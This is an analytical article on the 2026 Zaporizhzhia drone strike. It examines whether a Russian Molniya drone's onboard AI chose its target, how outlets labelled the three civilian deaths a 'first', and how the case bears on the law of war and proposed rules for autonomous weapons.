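Kramer wrote that it was unclear why Russia chose gas stations as targets. One possibility is that they suit a test of object recognition. They are mapped and do not move, so a planner can be sure that the drone will arrive somewhere with tanks and pumps. Russia was also already attacking gas stations, and may simply have added the new drones to that campaign.

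They may also have made it easier to learn the results. A drone without a radio link sends nothing back, which had also been a problem in the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. In Zaporizhzhia, the governor regularly posted reports and photographs of damaged gas stations within hours. Russian developers could have compared these with their list of launches, although there is no public evidence that they did.

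Under any of these explanations, the developers could have filmed a strike on a disused station or a mock-up on a test range, with tanks of the same shape, instead of a city gas station where people were buying fuel. This suggests that the people who planned the flights intended partly to damage the stations, and either accepted the danger to customers or wanted it. Russian documents or testimony would be needed to tell which.

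## What the wreckage shows about who chose the target

The deaths of 6 July count as an autonomous killing only if the drone could pick its own target and was acting on its own choice when it hit the wall. The recovered hardware and software are good evidence that it could pick a target, but they show much less about the last seconds of this flight.

### No antenna and no signal

According to Meduza, the drones had no antennas for communicating with an operator. A missing antenna is weak evidence in burnt debris, because an explosion can tear it off. But some of the drones failed to explode, and investigators could also check those for a receiver and its wiring.

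Ukrainian air-defence officials also said that the fatal drone was one of about six flying together and that none emitted radio traffic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. A drone flown by radio normally transmits video to its pilot, so the silence suggests that nobody was watching through the camera. Detectors would miss a drone that only received signals, such as an order to break off, but the missing antennas make that unlikely too.

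The radio silence is also the only technical evidence that clearly concerns the fatal drone. Everything else depends on which wreck somebody examined.

A pilot can still use a fibre-optic cable to control a drone that has no antenna and sends no radio signal. Russia was already testing a Molniya of that kind, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026). Zaporizhzhia is about 14 kilometres from the front, within the 20-kilometre range that a Russian blogger gave for such cables. But a cable-guided drone carries a spool and trails a long glass fibre. Investigators are very unlikely to have missed these in an intact aircraft, and no account of the wreckage mentions them.

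It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that nobody was flying the drone. But it may not have chosen its own target, since a preprogrammed flight doesn't need a radio link either.

### The camera and the Jetson Orin

DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) acknowledges that a missing antenna would not settle the question, but goes too far in arguing that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. Such a drone may need a camera and a capable computer just to find its way when satellite navigation fails.

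These Molniyas apparently had no satellite navigation. The radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov said so in an interview on 7 July, the day after the strike, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He said they plotted a route from what the camera saw, flew to a set point and then found a target. Navigation alone is enough to explain why the drones carried a camera and a computer.

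Russia has also put the same computer in drones whose targets people chose. DroneXL notes that some flights of the V2U, an earlier Russian drone with a Jetson, used the software only for the final approach, after a person had picked the target. The camera-equipped Shaheds reportedly also carried a Jetson, but operators seem to have steered them.

Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher who called the deaths the first documented case of their kind, gave the computer more weight. She told The New York Times that the Nvidia chips were the best proof that Russia is experimenting with AI, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026).

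This is convincing as a statement about Russia's experiments. The lock-on guidance that Bondar had described on ordinary Molniyas takes far less computing than recognising objects, so a Jetson on such a cheap aircraft suggests that its makers wanted it to do something more demanding. But "experimenting with AI" also covers software that compares the ground with a stored picture. The module doesn't prove that the drone selected its own target, and in the remark Tu.no reports, Bondar doesn't say that it does.

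### Terrain images and target code

The computers were not encrypted, so Ukrainian specialists could read their contents. They found terrain images and code that they said showed which types of object the drones had been trained to recognise and attack.

The images help establish the route. If they showed the approach to this gas station, they would be good evidence that people had picked the station before launch, but they would not show who picked the tank.

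Tu.no reports that the drone took the images in flight, while Meduza and Tom's Hardware report that people had loaded them for navigation. Images taken in flight might show the moments before the crash, but Tu.no was summarising the same New York Times article in another language, and its version is probably a mistake.

Only the code is direct evidence of how the target was chosen. Beskrestnov said the Molniyas usually ran YOLOv5, the neural network reportedly found in the V2U. This type of network draws a box around each object it recognises in a video frame and gives the box a label and a confidence score. The labels usually come from a short list of ordinary words, which an investigator can read without understanding how the network classifies objects.

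The standard version of YOLOv5 recognises 80 everyday types of object, including cars, people and fire hydrants but not propane tanks. If the investigators found a label for propane tanks, somebody must have trained the network to find them, which is hard to explain if the drone was only meant to fly to a point on a map.

To steer a drone, the program needs more than a list of labels. Another part has to decide which box to attack and pass its position to the autopilot. The investigators' phrase "recognise and attack" suggests that they had found this part too, but the code is not public.

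The network's abilities are also harder to determine than its labels. It might have a label for propane tanks and still confuse them with water boilers. Investigators could test this by running the recovered network on pictures of the station and its surroundings, but no results are public.

The table shows how the evidence fits three explanations of the flight.

| Evidence | A pilot in control | A preprogrammed flight | A drone that picks its own target |
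|---|---|---|---|
| No antenna | Only with a fibre-optic cable | Fits | Fits |
| No radio signals | Only with a fibre-optic cable | Fits | Fits |
| Camera | Fits | Fits, for navigation | Fits |
| Jetson Orin | Fits, for last-mile guidance | Fits, for navigation | Fits |
| Stored terrain images | Fits, as a backup | Fits | Fits |
| Code listing types of target | Fits, to point out targets to the pilot | Hard to explain | Fits |

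The missing antennas make it unlikely that a pilot was flying the drone, and the code makes it unlikely that the drone simply flew to set coordinates. Together they are stronger evidence than either is alone.

The makers may have copied one software package onto every drone and used only part of it on some flights. The drones aimed at recruitment centres, for instance, may have needed only coordinates. The code is therefore better evidence of what the drones were built to do than of what any one of them did. A less plausible explanation is that Russian developers installed the recognition software only to test it while the drone flew to fixed coordinates. They would have needed to get the results back, and a drone that explodes without a radio link returns none.

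Vadym Kushnikov seems to have used the phrase "preprogrammed tool" to mean that people had fixed in advance what the software would look for. He also described training in tracking objects, which a drone preprogrammed to fly to set coordinates would not need.

It is less clear how he knew that the training took place in virtual reality. A finished network does not normally contain its training images. He may have seen other files on the computer or inferred it from how developers usually work.

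### Who saw the evidence

Ukrainian officials, forensic investigators and drone experts examined the debris and read the code, but the New York Times reporters saw less. According to Meduza, officials let them see what was left of two drones with AI, and they took pictures of both Nvidia modules. Their article does not show the remains of the drone that killed Bubynets, Svirin and Karpiy.

The newspaper then sent its photographs to Nvidia. According to The Insider, the company confirmed that they showed its Jetson Orin, a civilian module for robotics and computer vision. Nvidia denied selling the modules in Russia, but said resellers offer them widely and that it cannot track where each one goes.

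Nvidia's confirmation is the best independent evidence, since the company had no reason to want its product in a Russian weapon. But Nvidia confirmed only the model of the computer, and a photograph of a circuit board cannot show what software was on it or which drone it came from.

The claim about the code therefore depends on people working for or with one side in the war, who had the computers for up to several weeks before the article came out. They could read the files because the files were not encrypted, but that would also have let anyone holding a module change them. There is no sign that anyone did, but to rule it out, an outsider would need a complete copy of the files and a record of who had handled the module.

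Ukraine has reasons to publicise Russian autonomous weapons, including its wish to stop Western electronics from reaching Russia. But it was testing similar weapons itself, so a public outcry about machines choosing targets could be awkward for Kyiv.

A better reason to believe the officials is that parts of their account were public before the strike. On 1 July, five days earlier, Beskrestnov posted that a Molniya with no control antenna had attacked a Ukrainian facility. The drone carried only a camera and a computer, according to InternetUA. He wrote that specialists had seen the same design in the V2U, and asked Ukrainians to report similar finds to him or their commanders.

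Nobody could have made up that description to explain the deaths at the gas station, but it didn't identify the computer. In July, TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* still presented the Jetson as a possibility. The photographs and Nvidia's confirmation later settled the question.

Beskrestnov was an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, so his posts are not independent of the government. Kramer's article mentions an unnamed adviser to President Zelensky who had written on social media about Russia's self-targeting drones, but this may also be Beskrestnov rather than a second source. By September the Russian news site Lenta.ru was calling him an adviser to the president.

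### Whether anyone read the fatal drone's code

The summaries of the New York Times article differ on which drones the readable computers came from:

- Meduza refers to the computer "in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia", which could mean the fatal drone or simply the type that had been attacking the city.
- Tom's Hardware writes of modules from "this attack" and from intact test drones.
- Tu.no writes that the chips came from drones that did not explode when they hit the ground. That would rule out the fatal one.
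- The Insider writes that experts had found the computers in the wreckage of "other Russian drones", but then describes the data on "the module" without making clear which one.

These accounts all retell one article, so they would not independently confirm each other even if they agreed. They can also be reconciled, because about six drones flew in the group on 6 July, and one or more besides the one that killed three people may have come down without exploding. A computer from one of those drones would be both "from this attack" and from an unexploded drone, and the code of the drone that killed the three people could still be unread.

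The fatal drone's computer may have survived. DroneXL's article includes a picture from Ukraine's military intelligence directorate of a scorched Jetson module from a recovered drone, with the markings on its silver casing still legible. A module can evidently survive a fire intact, but the picture doesn't show whether anyone could still read its data, and the caption doesn't identify the drone.

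Beskrestnov said that a Molniya intercepted over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit that set off a charge when someone opened its top cover, Euromaidan Press reported on 9 July. The charge was meant to stop anyone from examining the drone, and specialists had to get past it before they could read the computer. The Russians may have left the data unencrypted because they relied on the charge, or they may simply have been in a hurry.

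The public evidence does not show that anyone read the fatal drone's code. If the investigators read the code of another drone in the same group, it is reasonable to assume that the fatal drone carried much the same software. The inference is weaker if the code came from a drone that had crashed weeks earlier, because Russia was still changing the system. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, said the Russians were looking for the system's mistakes to correct them.

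### The wall

DroneXL and Tom's Hardware report that the drone failed to get past an apartment block and exploded near people sheltering there. This makes it harder to connect the deaths to the software's choice of target, because the drone was not aiming at those people and did not reach the tank.

If the software had already selected a tank when the drone crashed, the deaths were an unintended result of that selection. If it had not, they resulted from a navigation failure that any pilotless drone could have had.

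The software may also have misidentified something on or beside the apartment block as a propane tank, in which case the drone hit the object the software had selected. This would be the clearest case of people being killed because of a machine's choice of target, and the public evidence doesn't rule it out. The investigators seem to have relied on the code and the location, not a record of the camera's view, to conclude that the drone was heading for the tanks.

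Investigators could narrow this down without such a record. If they have the programmed route, they can compare it with where the drone hit the wall. A crash well off the route, on a straight line towards a tank, would suggest that the recognition software had taken over, while a crash on the route would point to navigation. The marks on the wall might also show the drone's angle of approach. Ukraine has not published such a reconstruction.

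The explosion had nothing to do with AI, but a pilot with a working video link would probably have seen the building and flown around it. This might not have saved anyone, because the drone would then have hit a propane tank at an operating gas station, and the fire could have killed more people than the crash did.

The software therefore affected where the drone exploded, and perhaps who died, but the danger came from the decision to attack a gas station beside an apartment block.

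### Responses up to December 2026

Russian officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the findings. Russian media had presented the technology as a success before the strike. On 1 July Life.ru, a news site with funding from Russia's digital ministry, reported Beskrestnov's discovery under a headline about how bad the new drones made him feel. The article called the drones an example of the advanced technology that Russia's defence industry was introducing.

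On 4 September Lenta.ru relayed another statement by Beskrestnov, who said Molniyas were using AI to find and hit targets by themselves. The two articles suggest that Russian media did not treat the claim that such drones exist as a slander to rebut. Neither is an admission about the gas station, because both sites were repeating a Ukrainian official.

The day after the newspaper's report, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to testify to Congress. Her statement added no evidence. According to Prokerala's *US Senator calls for Congressional action over reports of Nvidia chips* (2026), it did not identify the computers or explain how they might have reached Russia.

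Ukraine's military intelligence directorate keeps a public database of foreign parts from Russian weapons, where an outsider might expect to find the Zaporizhzhia module. For *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), the lawyer Mitch Jackson searched the 13 November version and found nine Nvidia records among its 6,377 component records. They came from weapons including the V2U, the Lancet, the Shahed and a new cruise missile. None came from a Molniya, and Jackson credited the finding of Nvidia hardware in that drone to The New York Times.

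Because of this gap, the newspaper was still the main public source for the Molniya's computer more than four months after the strike. There is little doubt about the discovery, since reporters photographed two of the modules and Nvidia recognised them. The directorate had published the markings on the module from the cruise missile, which dated it to March 2025. Similar details for the Molniyas would at least let outsiders tell one recovered computer from another.

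By early December, the forensic case was much as it had been in August. No laboratory or foreign government appeared to have published its own examination of the drones, and no one appeared to have published a correction or a detailed technical rebuttal.

### The five questions for Zaporizhzhia

The weapon could very probably choose its target alone. For the Kargu-2 in Libya, the main evidence of this ability was the manufacturer's advertising. For the Zaporizhzhia drone, specialists say they read the list of targets from drones of the same type, and the missing antennas fit their account. The main reason for doubt is that nobody outside the Ukrainian investigation has confirmed what the code does.

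The drone's software probably chose the target in this attack, but the evidence is indirect. The drone seems to have been on a flight that left the final choice to software, and no person could have made that choice once it was in the air. However, the drone may have hit the wall before the software had selected anything.

Three civilians died. The authorities announced two of the deaths long before anyone connected them with AI, so the deaths are the best-established part of the case.

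The deaths are clearly tied to a drone strike, because rescuers were at the scene and officials reported the cause that evening. It is harder to show that the drone was a self-targeting Molniya. Regina Kharchenko, the city's acting mayor, told CNN that drones had hit the city's gas stations 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July, killing four people, according to DroneXL. With more than two strikes a day, investigators would have to keep the debris from each one separate. They say they examined the wreckage of the fatal drone, but they have not published photographs or an inventory of it. The evidence linking the deaths to the software's choice of a target is weaker still, because of the wall.

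Outsiders can check the hardware but not the software. Reporters saw two drones of this type, and the manufacturer identified the computer inside them. That is more than outsiders could check about the use of the Kargu-2 in Libya or the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. To check the rest, they would need the code, proof of which drone it came from, and any record of the last few seconds before the crash.

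## August 2026: why the deaths were called a first

Nobody seems to have publicly described the gas station explosion as a first until 24 August, seven weeks later, when The New York Times published its investigation. The description came from Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS researcher, and was narrower than many later versions.

### What Bondar's statement leaves out

In Kramer's paraphrase of Bondar's statement, the attack "would be the first documented case" in which a Russian drone with self-targeting AI caused civilian deaths. The conditional is appropriate because Kramer credits the findings about the wreckage to Ukrainian drone experts, commanders and a forensic team. Bondar compared those findings with earlier cases, so if the findings are wrong, her conclusion is too.

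The word "documented" excludes deaths that nobody has traced to such a drone, and there may well be some. Russia was reportedly launching dozens of V2Us a day in 2025, and another strike on a Zaporizhzhia gas station killed someone three days after this one. New evidence about an earlier strike could overturn the claim.

The phrase "civilian deaths" excludes the Russian soldiers who reportedly died in the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut. It also excludes civilians who were only wounded, which may be why Bondar could make the claim after mentioning "civilian casualties" from the V2U in April.

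"Russian drone" excludes the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya and everything Ukraine has built, including the Hornet. In *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026), a Straits Times opinion article, Cory Alpert reported that Ukraine had used Hornets in June to hit supply routes around Mariupol "all without human intervention". But Alpert also wrote that they were programmed to lock on to targets, which could describe last-mile guidance. In *Lethal, autonomous weapons use in Ukraine*, Marton writes that AI in the same campaign against Russian supplies guided drones on to distant moving targets at the end of their flight, which sounds more like helping a pilot than replacing one. Neither writer mentions civilian deaths.

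"Such a system" means one that selects its own target. This excludes piloted drones, preprogrammed flights, last-mile guidance, and software that picks targets for people to attack by other means.

The best-known example of such software is Lavender, a program the Israeli army used in Gaza in the war that began in October 2023. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an essay by Rebecca Gordon, discusses Lavender after reporting the three Zaporizhzhia deaths, which it does not call a first. Citing +972 Magazine, Gordon writes that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and that it eventually listed more than 37,000 people. Two weeks into the war, the army approved it for identifying targets, although a check of a random sample had found errors in 10 per cent of cases. Another program alerted the army when a listed person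 came home, so that it could bomb the building with whoever was inside.

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's or the Pentagon's definition, because it does not carry out attacks. But it selected particular people, whereas the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for a propane tank. For readers worried mainly about software deciding who should die, Lavender's earlier use in Gaza is the more important case.

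### How other outlets changed the wording

By the next morning, news sites in at least four languages had retold the Times article. Tom's Hardware included all of Bondar's qualifications in its headline. The Insider kept "civilian" and "Russian" in both headline and text, but replaced Kramer's conditional wording with an outright statement that Ukraine had documented the "first-ever" deaths of this kind. The Israeli site Walla also kept both words. The headline of its *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026) puns on the Hebrew title of *The Terminator* and describes the deaths as the first of their kind in "the war", although the Hebrew could also mean war in general.

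The Polish technology site Spider's Web was more careful in its article text than in the headline and picture description. The headline of *Maszyna sama wybrała cel i zabiła. Ten dzień zapisze się w historii* (2026) means "The machine chose its target itself and killed. This day will go down in history". The opening paragraph limits the claim of a first to the killing of civilians by a Russian drone. The description attached to the main picture means "AI consciously killed a human", which goes far beyond anything the investigators had found.

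Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reported that experts believed these were "the first Russian-inflicted deaths without a human in the loop". Kramer had attributed the claim to Bondar alone, and it concerned only documented deaths of civilians. Semafor's sentence drops both "documented" and the limit to civilians, so it includes deaths that nobody outside the Russian army knows about. It also includes people killed by Russian landmines, because a mine has no human in the loop when it goes off.

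The largest gap between a headline and its article was in Brazil. The subheading of CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) says the attack was reportedly the first case in which AI-operated equipment killed people, while the text calls it only one of the first documented cases of civilians killed by a Russian drone that could select its own target. The subheading's claim is not limited to civilians, Russia or documented cases, and the Ukrainian test contradicts it if Kokhanovskyy's account is true.

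CNN Brasil's phrase "one of the first" implies that there were earlier documented cases, but the outlet names none. dev.ua also wrote of "one of the first confirmed cases" of civilian deaths. The OECD incident monitor's machine-written summary, *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine*, applies the phrase to AI-driven lethal force in general. It also states that the drone selected and struck a gas station, but according to the investigators, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall.

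The headline of Dubow's (2026) opinion article in The Moscow Times, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, is unqualified. In the text, Dubow wrote only that the strike "may be the first case of Russia deploying" a drone that chose its target and detonated entirely on the judgement of an onboard AI. This claim is about deployment rather than deaths, and it is probably wrong. Bondar had concluded in April that Russia had likely already fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U, and Ukraine says Russia was testing self-targeting Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia from May.

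The newsletter PeaceQuest made a similar change. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, cited the Times as apparently showing that nobody had previously documented a weapon in this war "choosing its own target". Bondar's statement, however, was about who died. Claims that drones were choosing their own targets had been in the news since at least 2023, when the maker of the Saker Scout said its drones were doing so.

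Gizmodo widened the claim more defensibly, writing that this "could be the first reported instance" in the war between Russia and Ukraine of a completely AI-driven system killing civilians. That wording also covers Ukrainian drones, but nobody had reported civilian deaths from Ukraine's self-targeting drones either. Meduza summarised the investigation in detail without calling the deaths a first.

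None of Semafor, The Insider, CNN Brasil, Gizmodo and Meduza mentioned Libya or the Ukrainian test of 2024, though Gizmodo and Meduza mentioned Ukraine's more recent tests in Crimea. The omission did not make most of the outlets' claims wrong, because neither earlier case involved a Russian drone or a documented civilian death. However, a reader who knew about the 2024 test would have had reason to doubt CNN Brasil's subheading.

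In November, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) discussed the 2024 test in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, a Tech Policy Press article about the treaty talks. He wrote that autonomous drones had killed humans "probably for the first time" near Bakhmut and presented the Zaporizhzhia deaths as a later case. He did not mention Libya, and he put the number killed near Bakhmut at at least two, where Kokhanovskyy had said "a couple of soldiers".

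### The main cases side by side

The table puts the five questions to the four cases that writers have most often treated as firsts, and adds who the victims were.

| Case | Victims | Could it choose its target alone? | Did it do so in this attack? | Did people die? | Can the deaths be tied to it? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | None identified; targets were troops and convoys | Probably | Unknown | None attributed to it | No | Not the targeting |
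| Saker Scout, Ukraine, 2023 | None identified; targets were vehicles | Yes, according to its maker | Yes, according to its maker | Not shown | No | No |
| Ukrainian test, 2024 | "A couple" of Russian soldiers | Probably | Yes, by a second-hand account | Yes, by the same account | Only by a later inspection | No |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Three named civilians | Very probably | Probably | Yes | To a drone strike, yes; to the software's choice, less clearly | The hardware, not the code |

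The Zaporizhzhia strike has the strongest evidence in most columns, but not all. Kokhanovskyy described drones that found soldiers and a truck and destroyed them. The Zaporizhzhia drone hit a wall on the way to something else, and may not yet have selected a target. The Ukrainian test, as he described it, is therefore the clearer example of a machine choosing someone and killing them. However, his account is the only public evidence for it, and he did not witness the test.

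The table also shows that the claim depends on the victims being civilians. If the drone near the gas station had killed three off-duty soldiers, Bondar could not have made the same claim, and the attack would have looked like a better-documented successor to the test near Bakhmut.

### Why this case got the label

Bondar's claim is explicitly about civilian victims, but it is harder to know whether their names made a difference. Kramer's article opens with Tetiana Bubynets running for her life, and many of the retellings give her name and age, so journalists evidently thought that such details mattered to readers. The names may have helped the story spread, but they weren't necessary for it to be called a first. In June, several outlets had called the Ukrainian test a first without naming any dead soldiers.

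The recovered computers probably did more to convince people. According to Kramer, the Nvidia modules and missing antennas led Ukrainian air-defence commanders to suspect autonomous targeting, and further investigation then confirmed it for them. Bondar, who applied the label, came closest to stating a reason for it by calling the module "the best proof" of Russia's experiments. Reporters could also photograph the modules. Gizmodo reports, citing the Times, that the circuit board was stamped "Made in China".

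Ukraine's military intelligence had reported finding the same computer in the V2U in 2025, and on 12 August 2026 it announced that it had found another in a new Russian cruise missile. Neither discovery was linked to an identified civilian death, so neither could support the claim that Bondar made on 24 August.

Nvidia's confirmation is also on record, but its effect on the label can only be inferred. Nvidia only had to recognise its own product in a photograph. In the Libya case, the manufacturer STM had to say whether its drone could kill without a person's approval, and it denied that the drone could attack by itself. Because the companies were answering different questions, their responses contrast less sharply than they appear to.

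The confirmation probably did more to spread the story than to prove it. Meduza and Tom's Hardware both put Nvidia in their headlines, and the Times published a separate article about the chips on the same day. The link to a well-known American company gave readers far from Ukraine a reason to care about a cheap plywood drone, though there is no direct evidence of how many would otherwise have ignored the story.

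The best-documented explanation for the timing is the Times investigation. By 9 July, Ukrainian officials had announced two of the deaths, and Beskrestnov had described Molniyas with a camera, a computer and no control antenna, but nobody had publicly connected the deaths to his description. The Times had a photographer with investigators in Zaporizhzhia by 24 July, and the label appeared when the newspaper published its article a month later. The August accounts that called the strike a first were retelling that article, so they are not independent judgements.

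The deaths might have been called a first even if a smaller newspaper than the Times had reported them. New Scientist had set off a round of "first" headlines in June with one interview at a press event. The Times had much better evidence, but the June coverage suggests that editors would have used the word with weaker evidence. Journalists had also been waiting for something like this. Kramer called it "a development long watched for in the war in Ukraine".

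Another possible explanation is that people had forgotten the earlier claims, and some of them clearly had. The record of "firsts" in this field is long and not very consistent:

- In June 2021, The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* noted that several publications had "tentatively declared" a first in Libya, and described the reality as messier.
- Four years later, The Signal's *Terminators* (2025) still introduced Libya as "the first known case" of killer robots sent to track, target and kill people, without the doubts.
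- Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how to attack Russian military*, also from 2025, said reports suggested that AI drone swarms had entered combat for the first time. New Scientist had reported the same first for an Israeli swarm over Gaza in 2021.
- On 17 August 2026, an article in Small Wars Journal called the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, the first "publicly reported" use of fully autonomous lethal systems against people in combat. Newspapers around the world had reported such a use in Libya five years earlier, even if they could not prove it.

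When Tom's Hardware presented the Ukrainian test as the first autonomous killings of humans, a reader commented that there had been reports of this from Libya in 2020. The reader suggested the narrower claim that this was the first time the people who launched the drone had admitted what it did.

However, forgetting probably doesn't explain Bondar's own statement. The limits she put on her claim exclude both Libya and the Ukrainian test, and someone who studies autonomous weapons in this war is unlikely to have chosen them by accident. Forgetting better explains the headlines that dropped those limits, though an editor may just have shortened a long sentence.

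### Objections to the label

One objection is that the deaths were a "first" only because of how the claim was defined, since almost any event is the first of something if enough conditions are added. The Ukrainian test came earlier if the definition drops both "civilian" and "Russian", and mines came generations earlier if it drops machine vision.

Marton, who teaches international relations at Corvinus University of Budapest, raised a version of this problem about the June headlines, pointing out that the New Scientist article mentioned autonomous drone attacks on vehicles in 2023 and that soldiers could have died inside those vehicles. The drones in 2024 were new in targeting people directly. If that is the important threshold, the Zaporizhzhia strike did not cross it, because the software was apparently targeting an object and the people killed were nearby. That makes the attack more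 like those of 2023 than the one near Bakhmut.

Marton also argued that critics of the Libyan story had set too strict a standard by confusing "autonomous" with "sentient". He compared the Kargu-2 to a spam filter, which makes decisions without being aware of them, and remarked that heat-seeking missiles could count as killer robots too. His description of the Kargu-2's remote control, which has a "strike" button and an "abort" button, shows how hard it can be to distinguish an autonomous strike from a human-controlled one. If the link fails after the operator presses "strike", Marton wrote, the drone has to determine on its own whether it has found its target, and the figure on camera could be an armed soldier or "Uncle Joe with a hoe".

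If he is right about how the drone works, STM and the UN panel could both be telling the truth, STM in saying that an operator had to press a button and the panel in saying that the drone did not need a data link to attack. Whether the attack in Libya was autonomous would then depend on whether pressing the button counts as choosing the target.

The reply is that every first is a first within some class, so what matters is whether each limit on the class has a good reason. Limiting the claim to civilians is reasonable because soldiers are generally lawful targets in war and civilians are not, so a weapon that selects targets without supervision raises a different problem when it kills civilians. Limiting it to machine vision is also reasonable, because machine vision widens the choice of targets and makes mistakes harder to predict.

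The qualifier "Russian" has no such justification, since a civilian death caused by a self-targeting Ukrainian or Turkish drone would matter just as much. It makes little difference at present, because none of the earlier cases in the table includes a documented civilian death. The public evidence still supports the broader claim without the qualifier, but Bondar did not make that claim in the Times, and it would require knowledge of many more countries' weapons.

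A more serious objection is that the label depends on officials from one side of the war, who recovered the drones, read the code and explained how the weapon worked. Bondar's reputation does not change this, because she was putting their findings in context, and an expert's comment can make a claim look more independent than it is. The Insider does at least attribute the documentation to Ukraine in its opening sentence, which says that Ukraine "has documented" the deaths.

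The objection is right about the code but weaker about the other evidence. Rescuers and local officials recorded the deaths before there was an AI claim to support, Beskrestnov had described this type of drone before the strike, and Nvidia identified the computer. "Documented" is therefore a fair word for the deaths and the hardware, but "reported by Ukrainian investigators" would be more accurate for the software's choice of target. Kramer's article generally attributes the account of the targeting to experts and officials, but many retellings left out this distinction.

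Another fair objection is that the label "first" goes to whichever case gets publicity. The press did not report the Ukrainian test for about two years. Headlines about the first autonomous killing would have appeared in 2024 if Kokhanovskyy had spoken then. If he had never spoken, there would have been no obvious earlier case to contradict several of the broader August headlines. Russia presumably knows more than anyone about what its V2Us hit in 2025, but it has published nothing that would settle the question.

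The location of the wreckage also makes documented cases more likely to involve Russian weapons, even if both armies use self-targeting drones equally often. Russian drones come down in Ukrainian cities, where local police, doctors and foreign reporters can reach the scene. Ukraine's self-targeting drones come down in occupied Crimea or behind Russian lines, where independent reporters can rarely go. If one of them killed a civilian, Russia would hold the evidence, and many outsiders would distrust it.

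There is only a partial answer to this. Publicity affects which cases people hear about, but it does not supply evidence, and the Ukrainian test was widely covered in June yet remained just as hard to check. Bondar's wording also allows for the bias, because "first documented" describes only the public record. If someone showed that a V2U had killed a shopper in Velykyi Burluk in May 2025, headlines that call the strike simply "the first" would be wrong, but Bondar would still have been right about what was on record when she spoke.

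## September to December 2026: what the case meant for law and the treaty talks

Whether an attack was the first autonomous killing has little bearing on whether it was legal. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, made this point about the Kargu-2 drone when writing for the Lieber Institute in June 2021. He called the debate over the first death by autonomous robot "misguided" from a humanitarian perspective, and thought people should be asking whether the drones could comply with the law of war, whether their users had employed them lawfully, and who was accountable.

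### Was the gas station a lawful target?

In Zaporizhzhia, people chose the gas station as the target, and the software selected at most a tank within it. If attacking the station was unlawful, it would have been unlawful with any kind of drone.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that Russia and Ukraine have both joined, allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. An ammunition depot qualifies by its nature, while a gas station does not but could qualify by its use, for instance if army trucks regularly refuelled there.

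Russia does not appear to have offered any such justification for the attack, and there is no public evidence that this station supplied the army. The frequent attacks on the city's gas stations that July suggest that the planners treated gas stations in general as targets, but they do not prove that the planners failed to assess each one.

Even if the station was a lawful target, the attackers had to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose a weapon and a time that would reduce harm to civilians, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm was excessive compared with the military gain. They could have attacked in the middle of the night, when few people buy fuel.

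They also had a duty to cancel the attack if it became apparent that the target was not military or that the harm would be excessive. A pilot who saw a child beside the pumps could have turned away, but nobody could have called off this drone. However, the law does not prohibit artillery, even though a shell can't be recalled once it is fired.

Nasu answered that commanders can meet their obligations in advance, by sending unsupervised weapons only to places where they expect no civilians. He did not think the law required human judgement at the moment of the strike. The attack of 6 July fails even this fairly permissive reading, because an operating gas station in a city is bound to have customers.

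The drone was also experimental, and people who do not yet know how a weapon fails will have difficulty predicting whom it will endanger. That would be an argument against testing it in a city even if its software had never chosen a target.

### Who would answer for the deaths

Gerald Mako, writing in Small Wars Journal about the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, argued that autonomy makes responsibility harder to establish. He asked whether the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state would be accountable when a weapon selects targets without human input. Nasu argued that such weapons create no accountability gap because military commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use.

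The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Mako also wrote that commanders remain legally responsible. He was partly concerned about whether anyone could reconstruct what they had decided. Legal responsibility for the deaths of Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy would fall on the people who ordered and planned the flight, but no public account identifies them. A prosecutor would also have to show what they knew and intended. A commander could say that he expected the drone to hit a tank and that a software fault sent it into a wall.

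Mako's warning about missing logs and video applies only partly to this case. No recording of the last few seconds is public, but the terrain images and target list on the recovered computers could help show what the planners intended. A manually piloted drone might have carried neither, and the pilot's video would normally have stayed with the Russian unit.

### The ICRC's proposed rules

In the August 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC recommended binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons that would ban two kinds and restrict all the others. States have not adopted these rules, so breaking them would not by itself be illegal. The table compares the proposed rules with the reported facts.

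| Proposed rule | Reported facts in Zaporizhzhia | Breach? |
|---|---|---|
| No weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain | Experimental software, with no public test results | Possibly |
| No autonomous weapons that target people | The software was apparently looking for propane tanks | No |
| Only targets that are military objectives by nature | A gas station could be one only by use | Yes |
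| Limits on the duration, area and scale of use | One chosen site and probably a short search, but its behaviour if it found no tank is unknown | Unclear |
| No use where civilians are present | An operating gas station beside an apartment block | Yes |
| Effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate | No link to an operator | Yes |

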